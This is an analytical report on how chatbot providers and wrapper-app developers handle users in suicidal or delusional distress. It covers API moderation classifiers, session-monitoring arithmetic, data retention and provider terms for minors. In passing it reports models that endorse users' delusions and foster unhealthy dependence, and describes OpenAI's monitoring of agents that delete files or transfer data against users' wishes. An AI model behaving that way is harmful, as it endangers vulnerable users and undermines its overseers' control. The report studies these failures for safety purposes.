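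In the statement that TRT World quotes, OpenAI said that it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations, and that harmless conversations can shift into more sensitive territory. The statement does not directly address the findings or include the possible objection that API results do not represent ChatGPT.

The objection would have been weaker then than it is now. CCDH published its findings before OpenAI launched parental controls, sensitive-conversation routing or age prediction, so an API test missed less of the software around the model. OpenAI has also since replaced the models ChatGPT used at the time. The findings are a serious record of how ChatGPT failed in mid-2025, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how ChatGPT or a wrapper app performs today.

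### Why an app and an API can give different replies

If the same message gets a safe reply in ChatGPT and a dangerous one in a wrapper app, the two may be using different model versions or system prompts, or ChatGPT's surrounding software may have affected the reply. Some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others.

Responses can differ greatly between model versions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August 2025 with the one released on 3 October. OpenAI reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The work focused on psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI, according to the company's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

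The improvement seems to have continued. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but outside researchers have found progress too. A team from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

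ChatGPT moves its users to a new default model automatically, while a developer using the API chooses a model by name and may keep a cheaper or older one for as long as the provider sells it. Some of the difference between how ChatGPT and a wrapper app respond may therefore come from the choice of model rather than from missing crisis features, and the developer could remove that part of the difference by switching models.

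Aquilina and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the system prompt affects responses, because they ran the same models under eight sets of instructions. One was a minimal prompt and another was a fixed prompt about safety. In most of the others, before each reply, the model assessed the user's distress or delusions, or drafted advice on how to respond, and the software added the result to the system prompt. A wrapper app's developer could build the same thing, but it would need an extra call to the model for every message.

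Asking the model to assess distress made its replies safer in ordinary conversations, but not when the user was delusional. Asking it to look for delusions and also draft advice significantly reduced how often it endorsed them, though it still directed delusional users to help less often than other users. The weakest models were also unreliable at spotting delusions. A developer who adds an instruction to watch for distress could easily, and mistakenly, believe that the problem is solved.

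All eight sets of instructions were neutral or protective. A companion app might instead tell the model to stay in character, agree with the user and keep the conversation going. The study cannot show how much such a prompt would undo the effects of the model's training, which is the more important question for many wrapper apps.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the surrounding software. Common Sense Media's before-and-after test of ChatGPT could not do so either, because OpenAI might have changed the model between the two rounds. Routing also complicates testing, because the model that answers may not be the one the tester selected. If a classifier blocks a dangerous reply before it appears, a tester using the app will record a safe result even though the model's own reply was dangerous.

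API tests can therefore make ChatGPT look more dangerous than it is, because they leave out blocking, routing and helpline messages. They can also make it look safer, because most are short, while a real ChatGPT user may have a very long conversation, or months of earlier ones that shape the reply. A good result for ChatGPT also does not carry over to a wrapper app, which may have an older model, a recklessly written prompt and no software to block a bad reply. Even an API test without a system prompt only approximates a wrapper app, because most developers write one.

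### An experiment that would separate the causes

No study described here sends the same conversations to the same version of a model through both the app and the API. An experiment with five conditions would do this, and would separate the causes:

| Condition | Model | System prompt | Surrounding software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older version | None | API only |
| B | Current version | None | API only |
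| C | Current version | A typical thin wrapper's | API only |
| D | Current version | ChatGPT's own | API only |
| E | Current version | ChatGPT's own | The full ChatGPT app |

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of the model version. Comparing B, C and D would measure the effect of the system prompt, which is the only difference between them. Comparing D with E would measure the effect of ChatGPT's software, a figure nobody has published.

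Each condition would need the same scripted user messages, including explicit disclosures, indirect hints and long conversations. Researchers would run all five conditions in the same week, so that updates didn't affect the comparison, and repeat each script because the replies vary. Clinicians would rate the replies without knowing which condition they came from. Researchers would count banners, model switches and alerts separately, since a poor reply beside a helpline message is a different failure from a poor reply alone. The test accounts in condition E would need enough history, and links to parent accounts that had been active for long enough, for the alerts to be able to trigger.

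The experiment would need about 3,200 replies in each condition to detect a difference as small as the one in Common Sense Media's referral test (77% versus 74%), at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. It would need only about 230 per condition to detect a ten-point difference, such as 77% versus 87%. Both numbers would rise if researchers collected several replies to the same script, because those replies would resemble each other.

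Outside researchers could run conditions A, B and C now, at modest cost. To run D and E, they would need OpenAI to supply ChatGPT's exact system prompt and confirm which model produced each reply. OpenAI could run all five on test accounts, without involving real users. It has already published comparisons between versions of its default model.

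## Filters and monitoring on API traffic

Every message in a wrapper app passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can scan it even if the developer has built no protections. Providers scan API traffic by default, mainly to catch people trying to misuse their models. They mostly leave it to developers to look for users in distress, and offer some tools to help.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

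OpenAI gives developers free access to a *moderation classifier*. As OpenAI's *Moderation* explains, the developer's software sends a text or an image to an address called the moderation endpoint. It gets back 13 scores between 0 and 1, with a yes-or-no flag for each category. Three categories concern self-harm, which OpenAI defines to include suicide, cutting and eating disorders:

- *self-harm*, for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it
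- *self-harm/intent*, for a speaker who is harming themselves or intends to
- *self-harm/instructions*, for content that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it

The intent score is the natural trigger for a crisis feature. An app could show a local helpline whenever a message scores above 0.8. None of the 13 categories is for delusions, mania or emotional dependence on a chatbot, all of which OpenAI has worked on in ChatGPT.

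The endpoint does nothing unless the developer asks for scores and writes code to act on them. Developers can now request the scores together with a reply, but the model still replies as usual, so the app has to check the scores before showing the reply. An inexperienced developer could easily get this wrong. If the app displays the reply word by word, the scores arrive only once the model has finished, when the user may already have read it. A careful reply that discusses suicide can also trigger a flag, so an app that deletes every flagged reply might delete one that recommends a hotline. Because the classifier can't process audio, the developer of a talking toy would have to transcribe the child's speech first.

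The classifier dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports its accuracy as the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to a category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold for flagging usually improves precision and lowers recall. The area summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds, with 1 being a perfect score. The classifier scored 0.841 for self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, the second-lowest result of the 13 categories. Its best result was 0.950, for sexual content.

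These figures do not show how often the classifier would be wrong at a threshold of 0.8. They also depend on how common self-harm was in the test data, which came from public sources.

### What the other providers and cloud services filter

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lists suggestions for API customers, from requiring users to create an account to having staff review flagged prompts. Customers can ask Anthropic to enable free additional safety filters that check prompts in real time. They can also choose to attach a scrambled identifier for each user. Separately, Anthropic runs detection models based on its usage policy, and may block a reply when they flag a prompt as harmful.

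Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because, according to Google's *Safety settings*, the models are safe enough for most uses without them. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass safety filters, but have no separate category for self-harm. The "dangerous content" filter covers content that promotes or enables dangerous activities, so it might catch a reply that describes a suicide method, but a user's message that she feels hopeless does not fit that definition.

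Microsoft filters for self-harm by default in the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Its classifiers sort content into four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). According to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, the default setting for GPT models filters content rated medium or high in both the user's prompt and the model's reply. Developers can change the settings.

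Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes filters that the customer configures. They cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model. As with Google's filters, none of the categories is specifically for self-harm.

| Tool | Who switches it on | Category for self-harm |
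|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Developer | Yes, three |
| Anthropic's additional safety filters | Developer, by asking Anthropic | Anthropic does not list the categories |
| Google's adjustable Gemini filters | Developer | No |
| Microsoft's Azure filters | Microsoft, though the developer can change them | Yes |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | Developer | No |

Two apps could therefore use the same OpenAI model and have different protections, because one developer bought it from OpenAI and the other from Microsoft.

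The Azure filter isn't necessarily better for a user in distress, though, because filters of this kind block content, and a person describing her own self-harm needs an answer. When one of Google's filters blocks something, the API withholds the content and returns an error code. If a thin app displays that error, a teenager who has just disclosed that she is cutting herself sees a technical failure. Automatic blocking is useful when a reply explains a suicide method, but when a user discloses self-harm, a score that the app can act on is safer than a block, unless the developer has prepared something to show instead.

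### Which harms lead a provider to act

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced automatic checks that sort API requests by risk. If a request looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the reply while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it can block that person's *safety identifier*, a code the developer may attach for each end user. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity, the clearest sign of which harms it acts on, though it warns that the criteria may change. Developers can also lose access to the model after repeated violations.

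OpenAI lets security professionals and biology researchers apply for "trusted access" so that its checks don't obstruct legitimate work. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, the company's built-in protections against cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and child exploitation apply to every prompt and reply, and developers can't turn them off.

Providers have the least discretion over child sexual abuse material, because the law requires them to report it. OpenAI scans images and files that developers submit, and keeps any suspicious image for manual review even if it has agreed to store nothing for that customer. Developers are supposed to look for such material too, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns them that the moderation endpoint does not replace specialised detection tools. For developers who are "ready to do more", it also suggests that when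 a child is in imminent danger, they refer the case to the emergency services and tell the child how to contact them. This advice is about sexual abuse, though it could also help a suicidal child.

OpenAI has also begun monitoring whole API conversations, though for a different reason. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* addresses the risk that *agents*, models that carry out tasks by themselves, will delete files or transfer sensitive data against the user's wishes. OpenAI reviews the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop some conversations automatically and alert the developer. The monitoring does not cover the older Chat Completions interface, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

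OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of these automatic interventions do not mention emotional distress. Providers might still act against self-harm content that breaks their usage policies. But a suicidal user is not misusing the model, and the usual penalties would make matters worse. If OpenAI treated a suicidal user like someone asking about nerve agents, it would block the user's identifier, which it says it currently has no way to unblock. Providers that monitored for distress would need separate ways of responding to it.

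### What providers keep

A provider can review a past conversation only if it has kept the text. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. They are separate from saved responses, so a developer who turns off response saving does not necessarily stop OpenAI from keeping the text.

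A developer needs OpenAI's approval for one of two arrangements to keep customers' content out of these logs. *Modified abuse monitoring* excludes the content, except in rare cases involving images and files. *Zero data retention* does the same and also overrides any request from the developer's software to save responses. Under either arrangement, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for ensuring that users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. Developers of apps for children under 13 must use zero data retention, so they take on this responsibility too.

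Under zero data retention, OpenAI can still assess a request while processing it, but until recently its systems judged each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a test of "Private Safety Processing", which looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine it, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share the conversation.

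Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention period for text from business customers using two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to their successors, including Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic says it keeps the text because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. It has since offered eligible customers a temporary exemption and plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

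The two companies disagree about who should hold the data, but both accept that checking one request at a time misses some dangers. Distress can also build up over several conversations, as OpenAI recognised when it developed safety summaries for ChatGPT. Neither company presents its new API monitoring as a way to find users in distress.

### A teen-safety filter that developers install

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI released teen-safety policies for developers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The policies are prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that developers download and use as a classifier. Unlike the moderation endpoint, which has fixed categories, gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever written policy the developer supplies, and reasons about the content before deciding whether it breaks the policy.

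Before the policies can protect anyone, a developer has to run the model on their own hardware, rent a service that runs it, or use the prompts with another reasoning model. Their software then has to send the content to the model with a policy, interpret the decision and act on it, for example by replacing a reply. OpenAI suggests using the policies either to filter content in real time or to analyse it afterwards.

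The first release covered six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent role play
- age-restricted goods and services

None of the six policies is about suicide or self-harm, although the one on body ideals may apply to eating disorders. A developer who wants to detect suicidal intent would have to write another policy or use the moderation endpoint. The organisation everyone.ai, which advised OpenAI on the release, has also written a policy on chatbots that encourage exclusivity and excessive reliance, which could be useful for companion apps.

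Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which also advised OpenAI, said that developers had often been starting from scratch and that the prompts helped set "a meaningful safety floor". The prompts do this only for developers who install them, and the developer of a thin wrapper is among the least likely to run a second model. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't include all of its own internal policies or safeguards.

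### Scoring messages and scoring conversations

Suppose a user sends ten messages in an evening, saying among other things that she is tired of everything, has given away her guitar and wonders who would look after her dog. Each message has an innocent explanation, and a classifier gives each one a score of 0.2 for suicidal intent. An app that shows a helpline only when a single message reaches 0.8 would never show her one.

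*Session monitoring* would consider the messages together. The simplest method treats each score as the probability that the message is a real warning sign, and assumes that the messages are independent. The probability that a given message is *not* a warning sign is then 0.8, and the probability that none of the ten is a warning sign is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times. The probability that at least one is a warning sign is therefore

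1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

This is above the threshold, which the conversation would have crossed at the eighth message.

Unfortunately, the same method raises an alarm about almost any long conversation. Take a harmless chat of 100 messages about chemistry homework, each scoring 0.02. The combined score is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

so the app offers a helpline to someone who is revising for an exam. The combined score can only rise as a conversation gets longer, and even a harmless one crosses the threshold by the 80th message.

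The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. If the ten ambiguous messages came from a novelist working on one character, all ten would have the same innocent explanation, and a classifier that misread the first would probably misread the rest. In the extreme case, the other nine messages would add no information, and the combined estimate should stay at 0.2. The scores may not be probabilities either. OpenAI describes them as the classifier's confidence and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate their thresholds when it updates the model.

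Averaging the scores avoids the problem with length but creates another. The table adds a third conversation, an otherwise harmless chat with one explicit disclosure.

| Conversation | Highest score | Combined as independent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten messages at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 100 messages at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 99 messages at 0.02 and one at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

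An app should react to the first and third conversations but not the second. A threshold of 0.8 on the highest score misses the first conversation, while the same threshold on the combined score flags all three. A threshold of 0.1 on the average catches the first but misses the third. An app that reacted when either the highest score reached 0.8 or the average reached 0.1 would get all three right.

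Even that rule can easily fail. If the ten ambiguous messages followed 90 about homework, the average would be only 0.038. Averaging only the latest ten messages would fix this, unless the user spread her messages over a week of separate chats. The software would then need a record that links the chats to one person. A developer has that record if the app has accounts and saves conversations. A provider has it only if the developer attaches the same identifier to every request and the provider keeps the text or the scores.

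A language model that reads the whole conversation could do better than any formula, because it can connect the guitar with the dog or recognize that the user is writing a novel. A developer could build this with gpt-oss-safeguard and a suitable policy, or by asking the main model to assess the transcript. It would cost more than the free endpoint, and the results of Aquilina and colleagues suggest that weaker models can miss delusions even when instructed to look for them.

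### Monitoring for distress by default

Providers could switch distress monitoring on by default for API customers whose apps are open to the public. In a modest version, the provider would score each message for suicidal intent and return the score with the reply. In a fuller version, it would assess whole conversations, link them using safety identifiers, and alert the developer. Hospitals, crisis charities and others with their own arrangements could opt out.

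The modest version would take little new technology. OpenAI already has the classifier and can return its scores with a reply, so the main change would be to do this without developers having to ask. The fuller version would be harder to build, but OpenAI's monitoring of agents already includes conversation-level review and alerts to developers. These changes would mainly help users of apps whose developers had never thought about suicide risk, where an optional tool helps least.

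Privacy is the most common objection to monitoring, and it applies much more strongly to the fuller version. OpenAI already keeps most API text for up to 30 days and runs classifiers on it, so scoring one more category and then discarding the score would reveal little more about anyone. Storing a list of identifiers for possibly suicidal users, however, would create a sensitive health record about people who may not know that OpenAI is involved. Scrambling the identifiers hides names from OpenAI, but the developer can still match them to accounts. Human review would intrude even more. Private Safety Processing may let the provider look for patterns without its staff reading conversations, but OpenAI designed it for business customers that can manage their own storage, which a tiny app may not be able to do.

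**False alarms** depend on the type of app. Take the same illustrative classifier as before, which catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| App with 100,000 users | Users at risk | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming assistant, 0.01% at risk | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| General chat app, 0.15% at risk | 150 | 135 | 999 | 12% |
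| Companion app, 2% at risk | 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |

The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, and the other two rates are assumptions. If they are roughly right, monitoring every API customer would give developers far too many false alarms, while monitoring companion apps could be quite accurate. The provider would need to know what each app does. It could ask developers when they sign up, but some would lie to avoid the trouble. Even if only 12% of flags were correct, that might be acceptable for a general chat app where a flag only brings up a helpline, but not where it leads to a call to the police.

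Fuller monitoring is less reliable on the API than in ChatGPT because the provider may lack context. When OpenAI assesses whether a ChatGPT user might commit violence, its reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, because automated systems can misjudge intent. A provider looking at API traffic may have only part of the conversation, and may not know whether the app is for writing fiction or whether a counsellor is already involved. Developers can supply some of this context, and the provider could make that easy by adding optional fields for the type of app and the user's age group and country.

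**The provider can't reach the user** except through the model's reply. This is the most serious objection, because a correct score is useless if the app does nothing with it. But the provider could send a short message and a helpline link for the user's country along with the score, for the app to display. ThroughLine supplies the helplines for both Claude.ai and ChatGPT, so both providers already have a source for the content. Developers would write a few lines of code instead of designing a crisis feature. The provider could also have the model reply more carefully when the score is high, which would work even if the developer did nothing.

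The modest version therefore seems worth introducing for general chat and companion apps, as long as the provider doesn't store the scores or use them to block users. The case for the fuller version is weaker until someone has tested how accurately it finds distress in API conversations. In particular, nobody should contact a relative or the police based on a transcript that a developer's software has assembled.

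Even if a classifier ran by default, a developer could discard its score and never show the helpline. Providers can't prevent that with a classifier, but they can require developers to show the helpline as a condition of using the API.

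## What providers require of developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all set conditions for using their APIs, but none of the terms described here requires an app to show a helpline to a user who seems suicidal. The providers ask more of developers whose users are under 18 than of other developers, though much of the text on younger users is advice rather than requirements.

### OpenAI's rules for apps that serve minors

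In a contract, "must" normally creates a duty, "should" recommends something, and "may include" introduces examples of how to meet a duty. OpenAI uses all three in its Under 18 API Guidance:

| Wording | What OpenAI attaches it to |
|---|---|
| "Must" | Obeying child-protection, safety and privacy laws; taking "reasonable steps" to ensure that content for minors is safe and age-appropriate |
| "May include" | Disclosures about AI; content filters; monitoring and reporting, with escalation paths for high-risk interactions; age assurance where the law requires it or the app's use calls for it |
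| "Should" | Taking extra care with minors' data and conversations; acting on risks; using OpenAI's safety tools; using its newest flagship models |

An escalation path is a set route from a worrying conversation to a person who can act on it. It is the closest OpenAI comes to asking for a crisis protocol, but OpenAI gives it only as an example of a reasonable step. The duty concerns the content that the app serves. If a 14-year-old tells a homework app that she wants to die, and the model replies kindly with a hotline number, the content was safe and suited to her age. The developer has arguably met its duty, even if nobody at the company learns of the message.

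"Reasonable" is flexible, so OpenAI could argue that a companion app for teenagers needs an escalation path even if a maths app does not. Developers can't be sure in advance, because the guidance gives no example of an app that fell short. It also doesn't define an organisation "serving minors", so the developer of a general chat app that never asks users' ages might assume that the rules don't apply to it.

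It is unclear whether OpenAI requires zero data retention for apps for children under 13 or only recommends it. OpenAI words the rule as "should not", but lists it among its regulatory standards, beside the legal duties, so developers would be unwise to treat it as optional.

The advice to use the newest flagship models may be the most valuable part of the guidance, because the safety of replies varies so much between models. Developers are not required to follow it, even for apps aimed at teenagers.

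OpenAI reserves the right to audit organisations that serve minors. It may warn those that fail to demonstrate compliance, and may suspend or end their access if the failure is serious or repeated. Because developers must prove that they comply, they have a reason to keep records of their safeguards.

### What OpenAI forbids in any app

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to both developers and ordinary users and consist mostly of prohibitions. Nobody may use OpenAI's services to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Developers may not offer tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials, for example by presenting a chatbot as a qualified therapist.

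OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) describes the November changes as clarifying, among other things, the protections for children and teenagers. For users under 18, OpenAI also prohibits:

- exposure to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content
- promotion of unhealthy dieting or exercise
- shaming of a minor's body or appearance
- promotion of dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods
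- sexual or violent role play

OpenAI has no general rule requiring developers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. It does ban deceit and impersonation, so an app that claimed to be human would presumably break its rules, but one that didn't say either way might not.

Two of OpenAI's rules affect developers who want to build crisis features. The first forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That exception should let a school tool look for signs of distress. The second forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as medicine, without human review. An app that automatically called an ambulance whenever a classifier flagged a message might well fall under this rule. The restriction is sensible, since most flags could be false alarms, but it means a developer without staff can't replace reviewers with software.

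### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. The rule applies to developers of any size, whether their users are adults or minors.

Anthropic also sets conditions for "high-risk" recommendations, which include those about assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The developer must tell the recipient that AI produced it.

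A live chatbot can hardly meet the first condition, because a clinician would have to approve the relevant messages before the user saw them. So developers have a strong incentive to keep their apps out of the high-risk category. Anthropic exempts general information and "wellness content", such as education on sleep or stress. A developer who describes an app as a wellness companion and instructs Claude never to assess or diagnose anyone may avoid the review requirement, even if the app's users are as ill as those of a therapy app. American medical-device rules create a similar incentive, as Woebot's closure suggested.

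Anthropic's policy requires developers whose products serve minors to follow a separate set of guidelines. But the guidelines mostly say that organisations "should" add safety features, which "may include" age verification, filtering and monitoring, and later call these measures recommendations. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which developers "should" use. The only firm requirements in the guidelines are to obey the law and disclose that the user is talking to an AI.

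It is unclear what a duty to comply with recommendations requires, but judging by the penalties, the measures seem to become binding in practice once Anthropic asks for them. If an organisation has a high violation rate and has not adopted the measures, Anthropic may ask it to do so. If the organisation then refuses, or the violations continue, Anthropic may suspend or close its account.

Anthropic's guidelines don't define the violation rate. If it counts breaches of the Usage Policy, it is a poor way to find apps that fail users in distress. A teenager who writes that she feels hopeless hasn't broken any rule, and neither has an app that replies only with sympathy. But a suicidal person who asks for a method may count as a violator, because Anthropic lists soliciting methods under its ban on promoting suicide and applies the policy to the end users of other companies' apps.

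Anthropic also accepts younger users in other companies' apps than in its own. It restricts its consumer services to adults, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*. When Anthropic decided to let organisations build its API into products for minors, its *Updating our Usage Policy* gave tutoring and test preparation as examples of the benefits. The exception makes sense for a supervised tutoring tool, but Anthropic doesn't limit it to education. A 15-year-old who isn't allowed to use Claude.ai can therefore legitimately confide in Claude through a companion app without Claude.ai's crisis banner.

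### Google's and xAI's rules

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bars developers from using the API in apps that are directed towards people under 18 or likely to be accessed by them. The second condition is stricter, because a general chat app with no age check is likely to attract some teenagers. On a plain reading, the rule excludes such an app whatever audience the developer intended. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) contained the same ban.

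Google doesn't explain how developers should keep minors out of their apps. It assumes that minors are absent, so its terms set no safeguards for those who get in anyway. The terms don't cover direct use of Google Cloud services, where customers have separate contracts.

In 2024 Google told developers to lower the safety settings only if this was necessary and appropriate. Its 2026 terms make developers responsible for determining which settings they need, although apps with less restrictive settings may still require Google's approval. Google also forbids the use of its services in clinical practice or for medical advice. It now also warns people not to rely on its services for mental health advice, but users of a wrapper app are unlikely to read that warning.

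Businesses that build on xAI's Grok models now sign a contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) are for business users aged 18 or over, but their rules on customers' obligations set no minimum age for people who use a customer's app. For the company's own consumer service, xAI's *Terms of Service* require a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17. API customers must also follow an acceptable use policy, which xAI (2025) applied to consumers, developers and businesses.

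Much of the business contract protects SpaceXSI. The customer is fully liable for what its end users do, and must have terms of service with them that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as the business contract does. If an end user sues SpaceXSI over the customer's app, the customer has to defend the case and cover the losses. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* similarly made customers cover claims related to their apps.

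SpaceXSI also requires customers to make reasonable efforts to send personal data only through a zero-retention version of the API, which deletes the text within an hour and keeps no logs, even for safety purposes. An identifiable user's messages about her suicidal thoughts are personal data, so SpaceXSI should have no record of the conversations that are most important for session monitoring.

### The four sets of rules compared

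The table covers the terms described above. SpaceXSI's column refers to its business contract.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors among the app's users | Yes, if the developer takes reasonable steps on content | Yes, under separate guidelines | No, if the app targets minors or is likely to attract them | No stated age limit |
| Crisis protocol | No duty; escalation paths are an example for apps serving minors | No duty | No duty | No duty |
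| Disclosure that the user is talking to an AI | No general duty; an example for apps serving minors | Duty for all consumer chatbots | No duty | Customers may not present output as human-made |
| Monitoring by the developer | An example for apps serving minors | An example for apps serving minors | No duty | No duty |
| Audit | OpenAI may audit organisations serving minors | Anthropic "will periodically audit" organisations serving minors | Google may review apps with looser safety settings | SpaceXSI may request logs after a suspected breach |
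| Penalty | Warning, suspension or termination | Warning, restricted access, suspension or termination | Not specified in these terms | Blocked content, suspension or termination |

OpenAI and Anthropic allow minors to use apps built on their models and advise developers on protecting them. Google's rules exclude minors, and it gives developers no such advice. Google's approach would be safer if developers followed the rules, but if they don't, a teenager using a Gemini-based app has fewer written protections than one using an app built on GPT or Claude.

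### A distressed adult

A general chat or companion app that admits only adults has few duties towards a user in distress. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid its developer from using their models to encourage self-harm. If the app exploits a lonely user's attachment to keep them talking, it may break OpenAI's rule against exploiting vulnerabilities or Anthropic's rule against manipulative techniques. An app that uses Claude must also disclose that it is an AI.

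Nearly all of these rules limit what an app may do. A ban on encouraging suicide, for example, doesn't require anyone to build a crisis feature. If a man describes a suicide plan and the app replies sympathetically without showing a helpline or alerting anyone, the developer has broken none of the rules above. Some replies may include a hotline number, but that is a result of the model's training.

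Providers' written policies protect minors more than adults. For instance, OpenAI's rule against body shaming covers only users under 18, although Anthropic bans such content for everyone. The difference is much smaller when a user is in crisis. The added protection for minors is then a list of optional measures and a possible audit, both of which depend on the developer recognising that it serves minors.

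Some of the difference is justified. Adults have a stronger claim to privacy, and an app should not contact an adult's relatives without consent. These are good reasons not to require alerts for adults, but they don't apply to a helpline link, which reveals nothing to anyone and can be ignored.

### Two founders and a "supportive friend"

A hypothetical two-person company runs an app that offers a "supportive friend" to users of any age. Users sign up with an email address. The system prompt, a few lines long, tells the model to be warm and to remember what matters to the user. Neither founder has clinical training, and nobody is on duty at night. At one in the morning, a 15-year-old girl writes that she has started cutting herself again. The same night, a 40-year-old man writes that he has decided how he will end his life.

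The Gemini API's terms prohibit its use in apps that minors are likely to access. An app open to all ages is likely to attract minors, so its developer is in breach before any user sends a message. The developer would have to restrict the app to adults. A box that users tick to confirm their age might not be enough, because minors might still be likely to access the app.

OpenAI's terms allow the app. Because the founders knowingly admit minors, they must take reasonable steps on content. They might add a notice about AI, filter the model's replies and choose a recent flagship model. They would also need zero data retention before admitting children under 13. OpenAI could still object that an app that invites users to confide in it needs an escalation path, but the founders could reply that OpenAI says only that reasonable steps "may include" one. Nobody is alerted about the girl that night,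 and it is unclear whether the founders have broken a rule. In the man's case, they have probably done everything the rules require.

With Claude, the founders must also tell both users that they are talking to an AI. If the girl asks whether she is depressed and Claude offers an assessment, the rule on high-risk recommendations applies, and a qualified person should review the answer before she sees it. The founders can't arrange that, so they would have to instruct Claude not to make assessments, which could make the app less useful to her. Instructing Claude to avoid mental health entirely would be worse, because it might also discourage Claude from asking how much danger she is in.

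SpaceXSI's business contract doesn't specifically address either message. It does make the founders responsible if someone sues SpaceXSI over the app, without the contract's usual cap on liability. This should give them a strong reason to be careful, but two people with few assets may not think about it until a claim arrives, and they couldn't pay a large one. The founders may also have statutory duties, regardless of the contracts.

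The founders could therefore satisfy a good deal of what three of the four providers ask without ever showing a helpline.

### Do developers know their users best?

Anthropic defends leaving these decisions to developers by arguing that they control the product's design, its users and what passes through it, and so are "best positioned" to deal with its particular risks. It makes this argument about child sexual exploitation, and uses nearly the same words in its guidelines on minors. OpenAI adds in its guide to preventing child sexual abuse that the right safeguards depend on an organisation's size, maturity and resources.

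Apps differ so much in their uses that there is a good reason for flexible rules, but developers can know their product well without knowing how to help a suicidal person. The two founders understand every screen of their app, but they have no training in telling a passing suicidal thought from a suicide plan, and no staff to read an alert.

Providers do help small developers guard against child sexual abuse. Anthropic applies its rules on such abuse to developers of any size, and directs them to a free programme with templates for startups, run by the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance. OpenAI recommends the same programme and tells developers to write a response playbook that sets out who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases and who makes decisions. A crisis protocol for suicidal users would have much the same parts, but neither company's rules for developers include one.

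The law probably explains some of the difference, since American platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. Still, the guides show that providers can give small developers practical instructions on a sensitive subject without designing their apps for them.

OpenAI's proposals to lawmakers are also hard to reconcile with leaving so much to developers. Its *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* calls on policymakers to require "AI providers" to deliver age-appropriate experiences and to reduce risks to minors through under-18 safety policies. That term could cover the developer of an app built on OpenAI's models as well as OpenAI itself. But if OpenAI thinks these duties are important enough to be law, it could already make more of them mandatory in its contracts.

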